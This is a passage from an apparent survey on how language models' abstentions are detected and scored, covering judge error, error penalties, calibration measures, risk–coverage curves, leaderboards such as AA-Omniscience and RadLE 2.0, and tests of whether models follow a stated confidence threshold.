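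The type of question may explain much of the difference between the two formats. In a logic problem, "Unknown" means that the statements neither prove nor disprove the conclusion, so a model that fails to find a proof has some evidence for that answer. A model that can't remember a medical fact has no similar reason to think the question is unanswerable.

*Quantifying LLM Biases Across Instruction Boundary in Mixed Question Forms* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) kept "Unknown" available as an answer and changed the instructions around it. "Instruction Boundary" is the paper's term for how complete or slanted a prompt is. One version of the prompt defined "True", "False" and "Unknown", another only named them, and a third added a user's suggestion that the answer was "Unknown". Half of the logic questions had a definite answer, and "Unknown" was correct for the other half. Each cell gives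 accuracy on the definite questions, then on the unknown ones.

| Model | Labels defined | Labels only named | User suggests "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63%, 27% | 12%, 70% | 21%, 93% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40%, 52% | 45%, 57% | 19%, 91% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37%, 67% | 19%, 62% | 5%, 98% |

Removing the definitions changed GPT-4o's results greatly and Claude's only slightly. The user's suggestion made all three models recognise more than 90% of the unknown questions, but they got far fewer of the definite ones right. GPT-4o's overall accuracy still rose from 45% to 57%, so a reader who saw only that score would have mistaken its deference to the user for an improvement.

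Models that read images used a similar option much less. Zhao and colleagues added an "I'm not sure" option to visual questions and told models to choose it when unsure. Average abstention rates for five open models ranged from 0.3% to 12.3%, depending on the model and on whether the prompt contained misleading text. Accuracy mostly fell, by up to 6.4 points. The researchers conclude that the lack of a way to abstain doesn't fully explain the models' failures.

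Some fall in accuracy is unsurprising, because accuracy counts every abstention as a failure. On questions without misleading text, the model ViGoRL-Spatial abstained 8.1% of the time, but its accuracy fell by only about half a point. If its other answers stayed the same, it was mostly declining questions it would have got wrong. The results vary too much between datasets to be sure, but accuracy may understate how useful the option to abstain was for this model.

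### Recognising abstention in free text

When a model replies in its own words, the simplest way to recognise an abstention is to search for phrases such as "I don't know". This takes little computation and gives the same result every time, but it misses abstentions worded differently, such as "The question doesn't give her weight". It also wrongly counts answers such as "Give 300 mg, and ask a pharmacist if you don't know how to use the syringe." Some earlier studies used embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) to measure how close a reply was to typical expressions of uncertainty. This handles new wording better but can still confuse a passing doubt with a refusal to answer.

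A language model used as a judge can consider the whole reply. By default, Kirichenko and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B each question and final reply and asked it to judge, "yes" or "no", whether the tested model had abstained. When they also included the tested model's reasoning, the judge detected more expressions of uncertainty but its precision fell, especially for s1.1, which had learned to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. Doubts that a model raises and then resolves shouldn't count as abstention.

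Human labels are the usual standard for checking a judge, though they are slow and expensive to collect. People also disagree, so it helps to have two people label the same sample without knowing which model wrote each reply.

A fixed answer format doesn't remove the problem entirely. In Kim and Jung's maths test, only about 77% of Qwen3-8B's replies were complete and in the right format, and it abstained in 89% of those. Counting the rest as failures would lower its abstention rate to about 68%, while counting them as abstentions would raise it to about 92%. A reply that hit the length limit isn't a decision to abstain, so testers should report such replies separately.

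### How judge errors change the result

The judge in AbstentionBench agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. The effect of the other 12% depends on which mistakes the judge makes. Suppose a model truly abstains on a share *r* of items, and the judge recognises a share *s* of the abstentions but also counts a share *f* of the ordinary answers as abstentions. The measured rate is

*m* = *sr* + *f*(1 − *r*).

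If the judge is wrong on 12% of each kind of reply, then *s* = 0.88 and *f* = 0.12, and *m* = 0.12 + 0.76*r*. A model that never abstains would appear to abstain 12% of the time. If half of the sample were abstentions, a judge could also be 88% accurate if its only errors were missing 24% of abstentions, or if its only errors were counting 24% of answers as abstentions.

| True abstention rate | Errors in both directions | Only missed abstentions | Only false alarms |
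|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 8% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 38% | 62% |
| 90% | 80% | 68% | 92% |

The 88% figure alone therefore isn't enough to correct a measured rate. The tester needs *s* and *f* separately, which means comparing human and judge labels on both abstentions and answers. The corrected rate is then

*r* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

With errors in both directions, for instance, a measured rate of 35% corresponds to a true rate of about 30%.

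If the judge has the same error rates for every model, all three patterns in the table shrink the difference between two models by 24% but don't reverse it. If its error rates vary between models, it can create a difference where none exists. Suppose two models both abstain on half of the items. The judge wrongly counts 5% of each model's answers as abstentions, but it recognises 95% of the first model's short refusals and only 75% of the second model's long, qualified ones. The measured abstention rates would be 50% and 40%.

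This matters for AbstentionBench's comparison of reasoning models with ordinary ones, because Kirichenko and colleagues checked the judge on replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model. The reported fall in abstention may well be real, since later studies found similar falls, but labelling a sample of replies from the reasoning models would have made its size more certain.

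### Caveats, partial answers and hedges

Some disagreements are about the definition of abstention and would remain even if the reader made no mistakes. AbstentionBench counts a reply as abstention if it doesn't directly answer the question, for example by expressing uncertainty, adding caveats or answering only part of it. A stricter rule would count only replies that give the user no dose to act on. The two rules lead to different labels for several plausible replies to the dosing item that omits the weight.

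| Reply | AbstentionBench's definition | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't tell without her weight." | Abstains | Abstains |
| "It depends on her weight, but give 300 mg." | Unclear | Answers |
| "Probably 300 mg." | Unclear | Answers |
| "15 mg for every kg she weighs." | Abstains | Unclear |
| "If she weighs 20 kg, 300 mg." | Abstains | Unclear |

The second reply contains a caveat but also answers directly, so two careful people could label it differently under the first definition. It is also potentially the most harmful of the five, because a hurried parent may remember only the number. "Probably 300 mg" is a hedge that doesn't mention the missing weight, so the parent doesn't know what to check. The last two replies are partial answers, and it is unclear under the stricter rule whether a conditional dose counts as a dose to act on.

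A single yes-or-no label therefore combines replies with very different consequences. It is better to have people or a judge label separately whether the reply identifies what is missing and whether it gives a dose that doesn't depend on the missing fact. "It depends on her weight, but give 300 mg" would get a yes for both, while "Probably 300 mg" would get a yes only for the second. The tester can then calculate an abstention rate under either definition without relabelling the replies.

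## Scoring correct answers, errors and abstentions

After labeling every reply, the tester must combine the counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions into a score for ranking models. Plain accuracy gives no credit for either errors or abstentions, so it rewards guessing. Testers usually correct for this by deducting points for errors, but the size of the deduction can determine which model ranks first.

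### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. A model that has a probability *p* of being right will, on average, earn

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

by answering. This is greater than 0, the score for abstaining, when

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

The right-hand side is the threshold, *t*. At *L* = 3, one error cancels three correct answers, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is right more than 75% of the time.

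The choice of penalty for wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A answers all 100 items on a test and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 55 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 35.

| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Model A | Model B | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 55 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 45 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −60 | 25 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −300 | −35 | 0 |

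A scores higher than B on plain accuracy (*L* = 0), but lower once the penalty exceeds one sixth of a point. At *L* = 9, a program that declined every question would score higher than both.

A model's total is positive exactly when its selective accuracy, the share of its answers that are right, is above *t*. A's selective accuracy is 60%, so its total falls below zero once *L* exceeds 1.5. B's is about 85%, so its total stays at or above zero until *L* exceeds 5.5. These totals hold if neither model knew the penalty. If B had known that it would lose 9 points for each error, it might have declined more questions.

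The same reversal happens with real models. Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models on the factual questions of SimpleQA without mentioning any scoring rule. Per 100 questions, GPT-5 outscored Claude Opus 4.5 by 49 to 37 with no penalty for errors, but trailed it by 5 to 7 at *L* = 1. These scores imply that GPT-5 was wrong on about 44% of the questions and Opus 4.5 on about 30%, so at *L* = 3 they would score roughly −83 and −53. Gemini 3 Pro led at both of the lower penalty levels, with 71 and 43, but it too would score below zero at *L* = 3, at about −13.

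### Chow's rule and credit for abstaining

Kalai and colleagues trace the idea to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of assigning it to a class. Chow's rule is to reject an input when the probability of the most likely class is below a threshold, which depends on the penalty for a rejection relative to the penalty for an error.

The threshold above follows from the same reasoning. An abstention scores 1 point less than a right answer, and an error scores 1 + *L* points less. Answering therefore loses (1 − *p*)(1 + *L*) points on average. Abstaining is better when this loss is more than 1, or equivalently when *p* is below *L*/(1 + *L*).

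A tester who wants to avoid negative scores can instead give 1 point for a right answer, *t* for an abstention and 0 for an error. Kalai and colleagues show that this gives a model the same incentives as an error penalty of *L*. At *t* = 0.75, A still gets 60 points, B gets 55 + 35 × 0.75 = 81.25, and always abstaining gets 75. B is first and A is last, as at *L* = 3. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because they find it easier to understand. If an abstention earns 75% credit, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

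### Penalties in human exams

Exam designers usually choose a penalty that cancels the benefit of blind guessing. With *m* options, a penalty of 1/(*m* − 1) gives blind guesses an average score of zero. For four options, the penalty is a third of a point.

The MIR, Spain's exam for doctors seeking specialist training posts, uses this penalty. A right answer earns 3 points, a wrong one loses 1 and a blank earns 0, so *L* = 1/3 and *t* = 0.25. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) gave four open models 1,552 questions from eight years of the exam. They used the probability a model assigned to its chosen option as its confidence. For each exam, they used the model's results on the other seven to estimate how often its answers at each confidence level were right, then worked out which questions it should have left blank.

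In all 32 combinations of model and exam, the best policy by this method was to answer every question. The models' confidence gave some indication of which answers were doubtful, but even the least confident tenth of their answers were right 30–45% of the time, depending on the model, which is above the 25% threshold.

Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues conclude that the penalty is too mild to reward a model for knowing its limits. A larger penalty would have changed the result. Gemma 3 27B was right on 38.7% of the tenth of its answers in which it was least confident. Those answers gained an average of 0.18 points each under the exam's penalty, but would have lost an average of 0.23 points each at *L* = 1. A penalty that removes the benefit of blind guessing doesn't reflect how much harm a wrong answer does to a patient.

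Penalties for wrong answers also make an exam partly a test of willingness to take risks. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses a third of a point, a candidate with a 35% chance of being right on each of 20 questions gains about 2.7 points on average by answering them all. An equally knowledgeable candidate who leaves them blank gains nothing. Likewise, a model can score badly because it knows little or because it uses the wrong confidence threshold for answering, and the total score doesn't show which.

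### Risk–coverage curves

If a model gives a confidence figure with every answer, the tester can work out what its error rate would have been if it had withheld its low-confidence answers. The tester sorts the answers from most to least confident, then moves down the list, recording the error rate among the answers so far at each step. Plotting this error rate (the risk) against the share of items answered (the coverage) gives a risk–coverage curve.

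Suppose model A gave these confidence figures on its 100 answers. The last four columns include all the answers down to that row.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Coverage | Risk | Total at *L* = 1 | Total at *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 36 | 40% | 10% | 32 | 24 |
| 70% | 25 | 14 | 65% | 23% | 35 | 5 |
| 50% | 20 | 7 | 85% | 33% | 29 | −27 |
| 30% | 15 | 3 | 100% | 40% | 20 | −60 |

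A's confidence is evidently useful for deciding when to abstain, but A doesn't use it that way. If A had given only the answers it was 90% sure of, it would have scored 24 at *L* = 3, almost as much as B, instead of −60. At *L* = 1 it would have done best by also giving the answers it was 70% sure of.

The curve also allows a fairer comparison with B, which might have a lower error rate only because it answers fewer questions. At B's coverage of 65%, A's risk is 23% and B's is 15%. B is either more accurate across all the questions or better at choosing which ones to decline.

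Selective accuracy is easy to game when reported without coverage, because a model can score 100% by answering only the question it is surest of and getting it right. Requiring an answer and a confidence figure for every item prevents this, because the curve of accuracy against coverage then extends to full coverage. Some researchers summarise the curve by the area under it, but this gives weight to levels of coverage that nobody would use in practice.

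A risk–coverage curve depends only on the order of the confidence figures. If A had reported 99%, 98%, 97% and 96%, its curve would be the same, but a user who relied on those figures would have accepted every answer at *L* = 9.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error measures how far confidence differs from accuracy. The tester groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group. A's gap is zero in the 90% group and 14, 15 and 10 percentage points in the others, so its calibration error is 8 points.

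This matters when a user applies a threshold. At *L* = 1.5, the threshold *t* is 0.6, so A's answers with 70% confidence pass. Only 56% of them are right, so giving them would lose 2.5 points.

Calibration error can fall without the model getting better at spotting its mistakes. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues found that MedGemma 27B's calibration error on the Spanish exam was 2.6 points lower than that of Gemma 3 27B, the model it was made from. But MedGemma was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and it was 2.3 points less accurate. It had mostly become less confident about everything. Both models were still very overconfident. Gemma's average confidence, for example, was about 99%, while its accuracy was 76%.

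That study used AUROC to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The three larger models scored about 0.80.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and separation. For each answer, the tester subtracts the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) from the confidence (on a scale from 0 to 1) and squares the difference. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. At 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one.

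A model can't improve its expected Brier score, where lower is better, by overstating its confidence. If it has a 70% chance of being right and reports 70% confidence, its expected score is 0.21, compared with 0.30 if it reports 100%. But it can still get a good score by deliberately answering wrong and reporting 0% confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
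| A | 60% | 8 points | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Same answers as A, always 60% confident | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Always wrong, always 0% confident | 0% | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

The second model reports the same middling confidence for every answer. Its calibration error is zero, but the problem shows up in both its Brier score and its AUROC. The third model gets every answer wrong and reports zero confidence in each, which gives it a perfect Brier score, so a tester should always report accuracy as well.

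Multiple-choice tests can avoid this problem by scoring the probability the model assigns to every option, as Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues did. A model then gets a good score only if it puts a high probability on the right option. That version of the Brier score runs from 0 to 2, so its values aren't comparable with those in the table.

All these measures are easier to game if the tester calculates them only for the questions a model answered. A model could get an excellent calibration error and Brier score by declining all but the easiest questions. To prevent this, the tester can ask for a best guess and a confidence figure even when the model would otherwise abstain, or at least report coverage.

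### AA-Omniscience and its "hallucination rate"

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs the best-known current leaderboard that penalises errors. Jackson and colleagues introduced its AA-Omniscience test, which originally covered 42 topics in six areas: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and maths. The main score, first called the Omniscience Index and now the Net Score, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore uses *L* = 1 and runs from −100 to 100.

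Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", named after the common term for a plausible falsehood that a model makes up. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. It measures how often a model guessed when it didn't get the answer right. A's rate is 40/40, or 100%, and B's is 10/45, or 22%.

The hallucination rate differs from the share of answers that are wrong, which is 40% for A and 15% for B, but readers could easily confuse the two. A model that got 99 questions right and one wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%. A model that got 10 right and 20 wrong and declined 70 would have the same 22% rate as B, even though two thirds of its answers were wrong.

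The rate can also move in the wrong direction. If B answered one more question and got it right, its hallucination rate would rise slightly, from 10/45 to 10/44. Vague replies can lower the rate, because a partial answer counts in the denominator but not as a wrong answer.

The current version, v1.1, dates from October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), it drops questions that had become too easy or were already public, adds new ones and corrects faulty ones. Most models score lower as a result, so their scores aren't comparable with earlier ones. On the leaderboard around the start of November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with a Net Score of 54 at high effort, a setting that lets the model reason at length. Claude Opus 5.5 had 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 46, both at maximum effort.

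Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its Net Score implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which gives a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, which implies an accuracy of about 59%. The table uses these estimates to calculate scores at other penalties.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | *L* = 1 | *L* = 3 | *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
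| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 45 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 | −130 |

These two models differ in much the same way as B and A. Fable 5.1 scores higher if the penalty for an error is less than about half a point, and Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher above that. Their scores are fairly close at *L* = 1, so the official score understates how much the choice would matter to someone for whom errors are serious.

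Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its caution came with fewer correct answers. It wasn't among the three models with the highest Net Scores, so it can't have answered much more than 48% of the questions correctly.

OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, ranked second to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on v1.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In September, on the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported hallucination rates of 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both at maximum effort. GPT-6 Astra was no less accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol, so it wasn't simply declining more questions of every kind.

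Artificial Analysis also combines nine tests into an overall Intelligence Index, which gives AA-Omniscience a weight of 15%. Accuracy accounts for 10% and "non-hallucination", presumably 100% minus the hallucination rate, for 5%. If so, A would earn 6.0 points, B would earn 9.4 and a program that declined every question would earn 5.0. The ranking is sensible, but it is odd that A, which knows 60% of the answers, would earn only one point more than a program that answers nothing.

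### RadLE 2.0 and confidence-weighted points

In July 2026, the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India released RadLE 2.0 ("Radiology's Last Exam"), which tests how well models diagnose medical images. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the test has 200 cases, and models rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 4. A correct answer at high confidence earns full points, a wrong one at the same confidence loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero.

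A panel of radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points. Claude Fable 5, the best of 16 models, scored 758. A doctor who always claimed full confidence and was right on 75% of the cases would score 1,000, so the radiologists' score doesn't mean they got about half the cases right.

The gap between the models and the radiologists was much smaller on accuracy alone, and Gemini 3 Pro almost matched the radiologists. The models scored lower mainly because they gave wrong diagnoses with high confidence. The lab told The Decoder that several models would have scored much better if they had declined more often. Open-weight models and those with special medical training were the worst at declining and attempted nearly every case.

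Fable 5 had the most confidence-weighted points, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising which cases to hand over to a radiologist. The handover measure combines the reliability of a model's own answers, the share of cases it handles alone and how well it hands over uncertain cases.

If gains and losses are equal at every confidence level, as The Decoder describes, the scoring rule rewards overconfidence. A model does best by claiming full confidence whenever it is more likely right than wrong, so the intermediate levels are never the best choice. With a maximum of 10 points per case, a model that is 70% sure would average 4 points by claiming full confidence, but only 2 by choosing a level worth 5 points. Under a rule based on the Brier score, a model would do best by reporting its actual confidence.

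The human scores give a realistic target for hard cases, but they don't measure everyday radiology, because the first version of the test deliberately used difficult cases. On its 50 cases, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported 83% accuracy for expert radiologists, 45% for trainees and 51–57% for Gemini 3 Pro. The cases and scoring have changed since, so comparing the two versions can't show how fast the models are catching up.

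### Who should set the penalty

The correct value of *L* depends on how people use the answers, so no benchmark can determine it. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's published rules for its models only rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which fits any positive *L*. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that models should never make up facts, but that failed attempts can be worthwhile in other work, such as coding.

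An organisation that plans to use a model can often roughly estimate *L*. If a right answer saves a pharmacist 5 minutes and a wrong one takes 45 minutes to find and correct, *L* is 9. This works for errors that someone will catch. For an error that could kill a patient, lost time is the wrong measure, and the organisation has to decide how many useful answers would justify the risk. A single penalty also treats a tenfold overdose and a tenfold underdose the same.

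Abstaining can have a cost too. If it loses *a* points instead of scoring 0, answering pays when

*p* > (*L* − *a*)/(1 + *L*).

At *L* = 3, deducting 1 point for an abstention lowers the threshold for answering from 75% to 50%. A doctor with no colleague to ask might reasonably accept a less certain answer than a doctor with a specialist nearby.

A single index gives developers a target and buyers a ranking. If laboratories chose their own penalties for errors, each could pick one that suited its model. Scoring with a fixed penalty of 1 prevents this and is probably better than scoring by accuracy for questions of fact. But it still rewards answering whenever a model is more than 50% confident, a threshold that Kalai and colleagues regard as wrong for many uses.

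Testers can avoid most of this dispute by publishing the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, because readers can then apply any penalty they like. Ravikumar similarly proposes that benchmarks score the three outcomes separately and also report calibration error and the Brier score. One run is enough if the prompt doesn't state the penalty. If it does, the tester needs a separate run for each penalty value, because the model may change which questions it answers.

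The average score across several penalties depends on how the tester writes the scoring rule. The table averages the scores for *L* = 0, 1, 3 and 9, first with points deducted for errors and then with the equivalent credit for abstaining.

| Model | Average with error penalties | Average with abstention credit |
|---|---|---|
| A | −70 | 60 |
| B | 22.5 | 74 |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 54 |

At each penalty, the two versions rank the models identically. But their averages across penalties lead to different conclusions about whether A is better than a program that never answers, because the error-penalty version gives much more weight to the result at *L* = 9. It is safer to report the result at each penalty separately, and to choose the penalties before seeing any results.

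## Testing whether a model follows a stated penalty

A penalty for errors can change how a model answers only if the prompt describes it. Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if the prompt makes clear how errors and abstentions count, and "closed rubric" if it doesn't. With an open rubric, the tester asks the same questions several times under different stated penalties and checks whether the model answers fewer of them as the penalty for errors increases.

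### Putting the rule in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues add a line after each question. For a threshold of 0.75, the line includes the words "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and sets the credit for abstaining at 75%, which is equivalent to deducting 3 points for an error. For a threshold of 0, they instruct the model to give its best guess and not abstain.

A model can follow a penalty rule only if the test states it. Students guess more in an exam with no penalty than in one that deducts marks, because they know which kind they are taking. If a tester secretly deducts 3 points per error, a good score may only mean that the model's usual caution happens to suit the test. Stating the penalty lets the model adjust its caution instead of relying on luck, so the same model can do well on plain accuracy by guessing and on a penalised test by abstaining.

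Users, however, rarely state a penalty. A parent who asks about a dose doesn't mention a 75% threshold, and a good assistant should realise without being told that a wrong dose is worse than a wrong film title. Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics are more realistic in this respect. Closed rubrics could also test whether a model can judge how serious an error would be, if testers could agree on how harmful each error is. The lack of a stated penalty matters less to a company that builds a product on a model, since it can write the penalty into the model's standing instructions.

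### An experiment with four leading models

Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models from late 2025 on SimpleQA. They stated thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties (*L*) of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points. To learn which kind of test would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces errors, they ran everything with and without a simple check. In this check, the model answers each question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise it abstains.

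Each cell in the table gives the average points per question without the check, then with it.

| Model | *L* = 0, unstated | *L* = 0, stated | *L* = 1, unstated | *L* = 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.17 |

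The check lowered GPT-5's ordinary accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42 but raised its score from 0.18 to 0.30 when the stated penalty was 1 point.

However, the check also helped all four models when the 1-point penalty was unstated, and it helped three of them more than when the penalty was stated. The penalty makes the check worthwhile whether or not the prompt states it. The open rubric has a distinct advantage only at *L* = 0, where the check no longer lowers accuracy, but the researchers used a different check there. Because the prompt ruled out abstaining, the model instead picked the better of its two answers. The gain of 1 or 2 points therefore came from the second attempt, so it is weak evidence that open rubrics reward abstaining on doubtful questions.

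The scores without the check are better evidence that these models respond to a stated rule. When the prompt stated the 1-point penalty, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the prompt included an instruction to guess. With one exception, the models also abstained more each time the threshold rose.

The models still didn't abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than always abstaining. Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence, but a negative total could have two causes. A model may estimate a 90% chance of being right when it is right only 60% of the time, in which case it is following the rule with a bad estimate. Or its estimate may be good, but it answers even when the rule favors abstaining.

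### Abstaining more without following the threshold

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried to tell these causes apart in small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). The study used 12 checkpoints, taken from three successive training stages of each of four models (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3). In the main comparison, the checkpoints answered 500 short factual questions under the rule of Kalai and colleagues. Half of the questions came from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which includes many obscure facts.

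Moon ran the questions with and without one extra line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average abstention rate of the 12 checkpoints.

| Prompt | No rule | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%, but that increase alone doesn't show that the models were following the penalty. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. The line also raised abstention by 50 points when the prompt contained no rule to follow.

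More abstention therefore doesn't prove that a model is following the rule, since it may just be using a reply that the prompt has named. Moon's results with other wordings also suggest this. At a threshold of 0.75, models abstained 35% of the time when a paraphrase of the rule told them to reply "I don't know", but 10% of the time when one told them only to "abstain". When the prompt simply allowed them to say "I don't know" and gave no threshold, they abstained 55% of the time.

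With the extra line, abstention was already 93% at the lowest threshold, so it had little room to rise. That can't fully explain the result, because four other open models abstained on only 38–66% of the questions with the line, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

### A procedure for checking compliance

Moon calls a model compliant if it answers exactly when its own probability of being right is above the threshold. Nobody can observe that probability directly, but a tester can check what should follow from it:

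1. Count the items the model answers at each threshold. Coverage must not rise as the threshold rises.
2. Compare the decisions item by item. If the model declines an item at a low threshold, it must not answer that item at a higher one.
3. Supply the probability. Show the model a candidate answer, state that it has a 70% chance of being right, and ask whether to give it or abstain. The model should give it at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9.
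4. Apply the threshold outside the model. Make the model answer every item, get a confidence figure for each answer, and keep only the answers above the threshold. Compare the score with the one from the model's own decisions.

Suppose three models have the same chances of being right on five items. The last three columns list the thresholds at which each model answers.

| Item | Chance of being right | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
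|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.5, 0.75 | 0.5, 0.75 | Never |
| 3 | 60% | 0.5 | 0.5 | Never |
| 4 | 40% | Never | 0.75, 0.9 | Never |
| 5 | 20% | Never | Never | Never |

Model X follows the rule. Model Y breaks it by declining item 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and answering it at 0.75 and 0.9. Counting answers doesn't reveal this, because both models answer three items at 0.5, two at 0.75 and one at 0.9. At 0.9, where the penalty for an error is 9 points, X gains 0.5 points on average and Y loses 5.

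Model Z answers only item 1 at every threshold. Its coverage never rises and it never reverses a decision, so it passes both of those checks. A compliant model would behave the same way if it estimated its chance of being correct at less than 50% on each of items 2 to 5. If the confidence figures were accurate, applying a threshold of 0.5 outside the model would reveal the problem, because it would also keep the answers to items 2 and 3, which are worth another 0.8 points on average. Giving Z the probability that each answer is correct would then help show whether it can't apply a threshold or just underestimates that probability.

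The comparisons across thresholds assume that the stated threshold doesn't change the model's confidence in its answer. Random variation can also produce reversals, so the tester needs a baseline from a repeated run, as with flip rates.

### How the small models did

Without the extra line, coverage rose with the threshold on average. The checkpoints made inconsistent decisions across five thresholds on an average of 13.5% of items, and the worst checkpoint did so on 40%. With the line, inconsistent decisions were much rarer because the models declined to answer nearly every item, much as Model Z does. The final version of OLMo 3 behaved as if it had less than a 50% chance of being right on 483 of the 500 items. Its best guesses on those items were right 32% of the time, so it wasn't extremely pessimistic overall, but it failed to pick out the items it could answer correctly.

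Moon showed the models their own answers to 50 questions, each with a stated chance of being correct between 20% and 95%. A score of 1 meant that a model switched from answering to abstaining exactly where the rule required, and 0 meant that it ignored the threshold. The average score was 0.04, rising to 0.18 when Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers. The Tülu 3 checkpoints could partly apply the rule to the numbers alone, scoring 0.30–0.51, but scored only 0.03–0.05 when the question and their answer were included.

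Passing this check doesn't guarantee that a model will follow the stated penalty either. Two larger open models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 with real questions. But when they had to judge their own chances of being right and the prompt told them what reply to use to abstain, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about 3 points.

To apply the threshold outside the model, Moon asked each checkpoint whether its own answer was correct and used the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence. Moon then adjusted these figures to match how often such answers were right. The resulting policy answered 46% of items at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, while the checkpoints themselves, with the extra line, answered 7–9% at every threshold. The outside threshold clearly scored higher for all 12 checkpoints at 0.5, but at 0.75 the difference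 was too small to distinguish from zero.

That adjustment used graded answers from the same set of questions. When Moon adjusted the confidence figures on TriviaQA and applied them to PopQA, the outside threshold at 0.75 led to answers on 29% of items and a worse result than declining them all. A poor result from an outside threshold may therefore mean only that the confidence figures don't suit the questions.

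Moon also trained the final OLMo 3 on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of items at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a threshold it hadn't seen, although it should answer more items when the threshold is lower. A version trained on four thresholds did better and almost never reversed a decision. But adding a request to keep the reply to a few words made both versions answer about 93% of items. Testers should therefore include thresholds and wordings that the developer is unlikely to have used in training.

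### Evidence from other models

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, responded little to penalties. Their test, RiskEval, uses questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and GSM8K, with stated penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At 100 points, answering improves the expected score only if the model is more than 99% confident. At high penalties, the models' average stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam was between 51% and 94%, yet they still answered almost every question.

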